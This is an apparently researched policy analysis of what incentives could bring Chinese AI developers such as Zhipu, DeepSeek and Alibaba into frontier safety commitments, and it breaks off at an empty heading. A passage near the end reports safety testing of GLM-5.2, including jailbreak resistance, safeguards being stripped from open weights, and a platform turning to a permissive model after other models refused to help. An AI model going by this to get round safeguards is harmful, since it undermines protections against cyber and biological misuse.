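# Inducements for bringing Chinese AI developers into safety commitments

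## What an inducement is, and what Chinese developers are cut off from

AI safety commitments are promises by the companies that build advanced AI models to test those models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to act on the results. No international body can force a company to make or keep such a promise, so governments that want one have to offer something in return. Washington can offer American developers public contracts, advanced chips, and help from security agencies against hackers and spies. Chinese developers get almost none of this. US law and policy bar them from most of it, for reasons that have little to do with how they test their models.

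Seven Chinese companies matter most here. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes GLM, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi. MiniMax builds models for text, speech and video. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models.

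If a safety agreement leaves these companies out, someone whom an American model refuses to help with an attack can try a Chinese one. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and neither the developer nor a government can later recall the copies. These models are also used outside China. DeepSeek's have caught on with developers and startups because they can cost far less than American ones, according to RTTNews' *US Bans DeepSeek AI From Civilian Government Systems Over Security Concerns* (2026). Leaving Chinese companies out also affects the companies that do sign. A developer that holds a model back for testing loses time to rivals that don't, and the more rivals stay outside the agreement, the better its excuse for cutting the tests short. How much all this matters depends on how far Chinese models trail the best American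 ones. An agreement among the leaders would still cover the most dangerous capabilities first, but it would gain only as much time as that gap, which might be only a few months.

### Inducements, clubs and a decision rule

An inducement is a benefit offered to a developer for making or keeping a safety commitment. The most useful kind is a club benefit, which a group's members enjoy and the group can withhold from everyone else.

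The idea of a club comes from the economist James Buchanan, whose article *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) dealt with goods that lie between the purely private, like a loaf of bread, and the purely public, like national defence. The usual example is a shared swimming pool. Each new member lowers the bill for the others but also crowds the water, so the club is at its best size when the saving from one more member equals the added crowding. The theory assumes that the club can keep non-members out, because nobody has a reason to pay the fee if outsiders can swim for free.

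Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*, from the same year, explains why withholding benefits from non-contributors matters in large groups. A member of a large group gains from the common cause whether or not he contributes, so a self-interested member lets the others do the work. Organisations that last get round this with what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to contributors or penalties that fall only on the rest. His examples include the American Medical Association, which gave its members a medical journal and help in malpractice suits along with its lobbying. Safer AI has the same problem, because a company that skips its tests still enjoys the public trust that its more careful rivals have earned. Everyone gains from safe AI, but that shared gain does not induce any single firm to contribute.

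A firm's choice can then be put in one line. It joins when

B > C + P

where B is the value to the firm of the benefits that depend on joining, C is the cost of compliance (testers, delayed releases, disclosure of things it would rather keep quiet) and P is the political cost at home, such as the displeasure of Chinese officials at a pledge that looks foreign. P can be negative if Beijing likes the commitment. B counts only the difference that joining makes. A benefit the firm would get anyway adds nothing to it, and neither does a benefit that the law denies the firm whatever it signs.

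Signing and complying are separate acts, which the line doesn't show. B therefore has two parts. S arrives with the signature, and K arrives only if someone checks the firm's conduct and finds it good. A firm that signs and changes nothing gets S − P, while a firm that signs and complies gets S + K − C − P. Complying beats merely signing only when K is greater than C. S is the same in both cases, so raising it gives a firm more reason to sign but no more reason to comply.

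### Government contracts

The US government is an enormous customer, and a contract is the simplest inducement it could offer for a safety promise. DeepSeek is almost completely excluded from these contracts, while the other six companies are less restricted than the word "ban" suggests.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from Pentagon systems within 30 days of enactment (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The ban also covers AI from entities that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 per cent. Contractors may not use such AI in performing Pentagon contracts. For other developers with a Chinese domicile, the Secretary only has to "consider" guidance excluding their AI, and only where he finds a risk to national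 security. Without that guidance, section 1532 does not keep Qwen or Kimi out of the Pentagon. Even for DeepSeek, the Secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for scientific research, security testing, intelligence and military operations, and mission-critical functions. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* (2025) noted that the same act bars the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek.

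On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products, along with third-party tools built on DeepSeek models, from agency networks. The order excludes the agencies' national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions, and the DHS secretary must review the order every year. DHS did not publish the order until 20 October. Contractors under the relevant clauses must now check for DeepSeek products in their work for civilian agencies and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, but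 the civilian order is broader because it covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's models, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

A softer rule affects all Chinese developers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, put a new contract clause into effect on 19 October 2026. A March draft had banned AI components from non-US entities outright, but GSA dropped that ban in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Contractors must still "maximize" their use of language models developed and operated in the United States, and disclose whether anyone has modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The disclosure duty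 would presumably cover a model tuned to Chinese content rules. The clause applies where the government is buying a language model as a material part of the product and puts its own data through it, so it generally doesn't cover a contractor's back-office use. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports an exemption whose limits matter for Chinese releases in particular. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down for fully open models, which publish code and data as well as weights, but the exemption doesn't cover models that publish only their weights.

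A developer is unlikely to regain access through good behavior. DHS objected that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, that Chinese authorities could obtain what federal employees type into it, and that researchers had found serious vulnerabilities in its iPhone app. DeepSeek could fix the app, but testing for biological or cyber risks would not resolve the other two objections, and agencies, not developers, request exceptions.

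Even lobbying for a change has become harder. Since 29 June 2026 the Pentagon has refused contracts to companies that employ lobbyists for Chinese military companies. According to Mondaq's *DFARS Class Deviation Implements Prohibition On Contracting With Lobbyists* (2026), that category includes firms on the Pentagon's "1260H" list, which it says support the Chinese military, Chinese organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and their affiliates. A lobbying firm that also represents defence contractors now has a good reason to drop its Chinese clients. Alibaba has fought its place on the 1260H list, and a federal judge ruled for it in late October and blocked certain Pentagon restrictions, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which cites Reuters.

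### The Entity List

The Entity List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names organisations to which American suppliers may not ship goods, software or technology without a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. An interagency committee approves additions to the list. The licence requirement also covers some products made abroad with US technology, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* (March 2025). BIS added some 80 organisations that month, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhipu was already on the list.

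The list covers only the parties it names, so a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company is not covered unless BIS lists it too. In September 2025, BIS adopted a rule extending the list's restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, then suspended it as part of the trade truce with Beijing. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, the day the truce expires, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

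Trade diplomacy also affects which companies are listed. The interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025, but in June 2026 the administration was still holding back the additions to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). By then BIS had made no additions since October 2025, the longest pause in more than a decade. It resumed on 23 November 2026, listing Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and six other companies in South-East Asia. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reported that Alibaba called the step "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. BIS cited a risk of diversion but, according to Global Times, no specific violation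 by Apex.

A developer that watched these events would conclude that whether it is listed depends on suspected military ties, chip smuggling and the state of the tariff talks, and that publishing a safety framework would make no difference. Staying off the list could be a strong inducement if safety commitments affected the decision.

### Rented chips

According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a company headquartered in China already needed a US licence before November 2026 to receive advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. (The disputed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China go through such licences.) But a Chinese developer could still rent time on chips that someone else owned in a foreign data centre. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds, and put Malaysia's recent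 growth in data centres at around three gigawatts, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

BIS closed much of this route with an interim rule released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An Nvidia H100 has roughly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote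 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of a similar speed to train its V3 model in 2024, so a developer can still rent a little over a third of that cluster without triggering the rule.

Splitting the work across several sites does not avoid the rule, because linked data centres count as one. Using a middleman does not avoid it either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not tell the supplier who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use. Chips already in place can fall under the rule when their use changes. Operators that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

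A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the parties file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that this is a licence requirement, not a flat prohibition. The rule also excludes computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product for a user, if someone files a report with BIS. This exclusion is valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, but it does not cover the training of frontier models, which is the activity that safety commitments are about.

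BIS says it will judge licence applications case by case. This is the only place in these rules where an inducement might fit, because a licence can carry conditions and safety testing could be one of them. None of the law firms' accounts mentions such a condition, so this is only an idea for now. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### Pax Silica and the security agencies

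Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains among countries that trust one another. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. On 15 November 2026, those six and Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates announced the San Francisco Declaration. VOA (2026) reported that they agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power and networks that the industry runs on. Working groups are planned, including one on economic hubs that attract AI investment. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reported that officials also expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign, and quoted a source as saying that the text does not single out China.

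Even if that is so, it changes little for a Chinese developer. Pax Silica is a club in Buchanan's sense, but its members are states, so Zhipu cannot apply. Whatever the members share reaches companies through their governments, and China's foreign ministry has already said that it opposes "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, in VOA's paraphrase.

Chinese developers are also cut off from the help of US security agencies, but here the barrier is practical. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers of frontier models to submit them voluntarily to the US government for review up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. It also sets up a classified process for benchmarking models and a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An American company benefits because specialists with access to secret intelligence test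 its model and may warn it of attacks. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) presents the scheme as one between frontier developers in general and the federal government, and does not mention nationality. But classified results go to people with security clearances, and two of the agencies behind the scheme, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, joined the FBI in September in accusing six Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale. It seems unlikely that those agencies would brief Moonshot on its weak points, or that Moonshot would give them an unreleased model.

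### Five questions for any inducement

Because so many inducements are unavailable to Chinese developers, those that remain have to pass a stricter test than whether a company would like them. Five questions make up most of that test.

1. **Can the benefit legally and practically reach the firm?** Federal contracts fail on the law for DeepSeek. Classified briefings fail in practice, whatever the law allows. In either case the benefit adds nothing to B.

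2. **Can the giver withhold it from firms that do not commit?** A published testing method is useful to everyone who reads it, signatory or not. It may improve safety, but it gives nobody a reason to sign.

3. **Does the firm value it?** What a company has paid or given up for something is better evidence than what its executives say at conferences. US federal business may be worth little to a developer that never had any, and renting chips in Malaysia was plainly worth a lot.

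4. **Does it depend on conduct or only on a signature?** This is the difference between K and S. A benefit depends on conduct only if somebody checks what the firm does and can take the benefit away again.

5. **What does it cost the giver?** An invitation costs a seat and perhaps some embarrassment. Advanced chips cost far more, because a Chinese developer can use them to train models that compete with American ones or serve the Chinese military, and they are also what the developers want most.

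## Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI: Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea wanted developers of advanced AI, including Chinese ones, to sign a common set of safety promises at their May 2024 summit in Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the promises approached Chinese companies before the summit because they realised how much the project needed the world's second AI power. Most of the Chinese companies didn't sign, though Singer doesn't think this necessarily shows a lack of interest.

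On 21 May 2024 the two governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, with 16 signatories, of which Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The others included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with G42 from Abu Dhabi and Mistral from France. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), singled out Zhipu and an Emirati research institute before giving the full list.

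Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025. 01.AI specialises in open models and was founded by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former Google and Microsoft executive. MLex (2025) found both companies' names in an update to a UK government document, alongside the American chipmaker Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic. The additions brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. The timing was odd, because the companies joined three days before the Paris summit, and signatories were supposed to publish their safety plans before it began. MLex reported no explanation from either company, and the UK technology ministry did not respond to its questions.

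### What the signatories promised

The main promise is to publish a safety framework, a document that states the severe risks a developer tests for, the thresholds it sets and what it will do when a model reaches one. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes".

Under Outcome 1, companies must assess their models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They must also explain how they chose those thresholds and give specific examples. Anthropic's framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological,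 radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies must also set out how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by guarding its unreleased weights. If they cannot do so, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Under Outcome 2, someone inside the company must be responsible for the framework and have the resources to carry it out. Under Outcome 3, companies tell the public how they are implementing these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking them.

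A Chinese company can accept these terms more easily than one might expect. Companies take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, the government of the country where they are headquartered. They share details too sensitive to publish with the same actors. Zhipu could therefore keep every promise without showing anything confidential to the British or American government, which reduces the political drawbacks of signing (the P of the decision rule). It also means foreign governments would learn little beyond what Zhipu chose to publish.

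The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which they define as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model trails the leaders by six months could argue that it has nothing to report, even if that model is more dangerous than anything that existed when the company signed. The commitments also provide no inspector, no penalty and no way to expel a company that ignores them.

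### What Zhipu could hope to gain

In the UK government press release, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) might transform many aspects of life and that developers had a crucial responsibility to make it safe. He mentioned no benefit to Zhipu, but people rarely do in such statements.

The rest is inference. If the organisers badly needed Chinese participation and most companies were holding back, Zhipu's agreement was scarce and therefore valuable to them. Zhipu was five years old and ranked third among China's business-facing suppliers of language models, according to Singer. Signing put it on the same list as Google and Microsoft, which might well be useful to a company that sells to other businesses, in China as much as abroad.

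Signing probably carried only modest political risk for Zhipu. The G7, the EU, Singapore, Australia and South Korea backed the companies' pledge with a broader declaration, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft*, so Zhipu was joining an event in which its own government did not have a leading role. But Beijing had signed the declaration of the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, and often praises it. Singer does suggest that firm red lines for models could make officials uncomfortable, because they could look too restrictive when the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He uses this to explain why the Alliance commitments of December 2024 are softer on red lines, but it might also explain why other Chinese companies stayed away from Seoul.

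A British ministry can offer Chinese companies a place on the list of signatories without breaking any export law and at almost no cost, and it can leave out companies that don't sign. It is harder to tell how much Zhipu valued being listed, because the company gave up very little in return, which makes its signature alone weak evidence.

### The Entity List, eight months later

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List. The rule (Federal Register, 2025) covers the main company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine related firms. The department said these companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It named no military customer or project and did not mention AI safety.

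Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It claimed to have all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect on its business (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*). The claim deserves some doubt, since a company in that position would want to reassure its investors. Zhipu also cited its safety record in its defence, saying it had always promoted AI with the highest safety standards, but this did not change the decision.

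Signing the Seoul commitments could not protect Zhipu from American export controls, because Britain and South Korea collected the signatures and neither sets American export policy. The officials who do were asking whether Zhipu helps the Chinese military, which a company can do even if it tests its models carefully for biological risks.

Removing Zhipu from the list as a reward for good conduct would require a unanimous vote of the committee that runs it, whereas adding a company takes only a majority. The committee has members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, so the Pentagon alone could keep Zhipu on the list. The committee does remove organisations for diplomatic reasons. The rule that added Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations to support energy cooperation with India. But Washington was courting India as a partner,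 and none of the three was accused of helping a rival's army.

MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) described the listing as a downside of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government and predicted that it would damage international cooperation. The evidence since then is mixed. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments three weeks later, although they may have decided to before the listing. Zhipu kept answering a Western non-profit's questions about its safety work but did not publish the framework it had promised.

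### No frameworks

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the companies that have published a safety framework. In December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, METR counted twelve, all Seoul signatories and none Chinese. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies without a framework, along with Mistral, Inflection AI and the Emirati institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia and Magic, which joined on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI, had both published frameworks.

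By then, 12 of the 17 non-Chinese signatories had kept the central promise, and none of the three Chinese ones had. If chance alone decided which companies kept it, all three Chinese companies would be among the eight that METR did not count about one time in 20 (56 of the 1,140 possible sets of three). This doesn't show that nationality is the cause, because most of the companies that published are much larger than 01.AI, and several have had other reasons to publish. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites and comply with it. Some Western companies may therefore have followed through more because of law than because of the Seoul commitments.

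Zhipu had still not published a safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Index does not grade MiniMax or 01.AI, so the latest firm evidence for them is METR's December 2025 list. The organisers do not seem to have removed any signatory for failing to publish one. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has been updated only once, to add names.

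A company that signs and then does nothing therefore stays on the list beside the companies that complied. In the decision rule's terms, the list offered Zhipu some S but no K. The organisers could have listed publishers and non-publishers separately, or made a place at the next summit depend on publication. Either change would have had little downside for them beyond some awkwardness with Mistral and the other non-Chinese laggards.

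Even a published framework would be only modest evidence of safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the twelve frameworks a median score of about 18 per cent, and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would get 54 per cent. It also found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. The companies with the best frameworks have also been retreating from the hardest promise, which is to pause on their own as they approach a red line. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some now made a pause depend on what their competitors do. Zhipu is therefore unlikely to lose face over this promise.

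### Zhipu's grades beside those of non-signatories

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each grading the areas they knew best. The Institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas, using the American scale that runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

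The Institute also sent every company a questionnaire of 35 questions on its whistleblowing rules, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. Zhipu answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time since the Index began, xAI did not. The panel credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers and having some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and handling threats from models used inside the company, but it found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel. It also objected to Zhipu's reliance on government guidance for the most extreme risks, which it called "complete passivity".

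The table shows the three Chinese companies in the Index, together with the two lowest-scoring signatories from elsewhere.

| Company | Signed Seoul commitments | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
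| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

In the Index, Zhipu scored a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba, which never signed the commitments. Both scored clearly higher than DeepSeek. Two of the seven signatories in the Index, xAI and Mistral, scored below Alibaba, while another, Anthropic, came top with a C+. Zhipu's grade was lower than the D it received in the previous edition.

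None of this can prove that signing made no difference. The comparison covers one Chinese signatory and two non-signatories, too few to support a statistical conclusion, and the companies differ in other ways. Nobody knows how Zhipu would have behaved had it not signed. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, but it had signed the Alliance commitments. The grades are also partly circular, because adherence to the Seoul commitments is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Answering the questionnaire is another, so Zhipu could gain credit for these two alone. The panel thought that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected China's rules, which may be why Zhipu and Alibaba could get a D- for safety frameworks without having published any.

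### GLM-5.2, a letter and a delayed release

Policy grades can miss how a model behaves. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, too late for the Index. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, tested it on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability.

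Refusal counts can mislead, since a model that refuses every security question is also useless to people defending networks. But government testers reached broadly similar results. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits. Its biology findings were less stark than SaferAI's. GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive questions, though fewer than American models did, and it seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which blacklisted Zhipu, and this makes the favourable finding more believable. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for hacking that it had tested, about level with closed models from four to seven months earlier.

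That lag would let Zhipu argue that GLM-5.2 falls outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI. The open weights are the larger problem, because anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. Zhipu can therefore fulfil a promise to mitigate risks only before it releases the model.

Zhipu also has a commercial reason to leave its models permissive. After a breach involving OpenAI's models, the software platform Hugging Face investigated with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu would lose some of that business if its models refused more requests, and signing the Seoul commitments does not make up for the loss.

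In July 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wrote to employees about a plan called "Touch High", which puts research on artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term sales. He listed four technical priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance". He also named mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, as a major direction for safety research, according to TechNode, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost. An internal letter is somewhat better evidence of Zhipu's intentions than a quote in a summit press release, because it is written to the people who would have to do the work. But the letter doesn't commit Zhipu to any threshold or date, and the other three priorities would all make its models harder to control.

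Zhipu took a more concrete step on 14 August. It announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu had trained the model for this kind of work.

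The delay is the closest that Zhipu has come to doing what it promised at Seoul, but there is no sign that the promise caused it. American developers were also slowing releases over security risks, and the announcement also served as advertising. On the same day, Zhipu opened a website where it claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It conceded that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used them. Under the Seoul commitments, Zhipu should have said beforehand which test results would make it withhold the weights permanently. Without published thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell whether any result would have led it to do so.

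## Invitations to the international AI summits

The Seoul commitments came out of a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. An invited developer gets to meet ministers and the heads of rival companies. But the host can trade an invitation for a safety commitment only if the developer wants to attend and the host is prepared to turn some developers away.

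### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain devoted the first summit to the severe risks of the most advanced models, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak decided to invite China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to reconsider and work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). She argued in her letter, quoted in the South China Morning Post, that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Sunak answered, in The Independent, that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

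The British government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, but not Zhipu. It also includes the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

Britain's welcome was half-hearted. It did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in the second day's ministerial meeting, and the Chinese delegate, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui, was absent from the official handshakes and group photograph. His ministry announced a day later that he had attended the meeting anyway, according to The Japan Times (2023).

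China and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises the risks of frontier AI but requires no action. Leading AI companies separately made a non-binding agreement to submit new models for independent safety tests (UKTN, 2023). Alibaba and Tencent were not among those companies, and they may never have been asked.

Both could have signed the Seoul commitments six months later, but neither did. Zhipu, which had not been on the Bletchley list, signed. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that China sent representatives to Seoul but did not adopt the leaders' declaration. It also mentioned Zhipu's signature without criticism, a small sign that Beijing did not mind a company signing something the government had not signed.

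### Paris

China took the Paris summit of February 2025 more seriously than the earlier summits. It sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, one of 24 Politburo members, as Xi Jinping's special representative, and it signed the final statement, which the United States and Britain did not sign. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the summit produced no concrete safety measures of the kind agreed at Bletchley and Seoul.

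Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, whose author attended some of the side events, reports that several Chinese developers came. MiniMax and 01.AI had just quietly joined the Seoul commitments. The search company Baidu and the computer maker Lenovo, which have not signed those commitments, became founding members of a French alliance for environmentally sustainable AI, together with 35 American and European companies. A Western host evidently did not deter Baidu and Lenovo from joining an environmental initiative.

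### CnAISDA and the network of safety institutes

At the Paris summit, China also presented its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study the risks of AI and in some cases test models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Bletchley. In Seoul, a group of governments agreed to connect such institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

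China was missing from the network, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) could not establish why. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, the Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, or officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then getting no invitation. According to Geopolitechs, some members of the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network as an attempt to standardise model testing within the West and so create a system of rules without China.

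The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at an official side event of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (2025), several Chinese groups had been bidding to become the national institute, and a coalition spared the government from choosing among them.

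CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues found that it had no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. An official of China's main economic planning agency later confirmed that CnAISDA had government backing, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

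None of CnAISDA's eight members is an AI company. Developers are involved only as signatories of the Alliance commitments, which CnAISDA reissued in slightly expanded form in July 2025, this time without DeepSeek as a signatory. Cooperation with American testers also became harder a month after the launch, when the United States added the Beijing Academy to the Entity List. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it is unclear exactly when a technical conversation about AI becomes a transfer of technology, and that uncertainty deters people.

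### New Delhi

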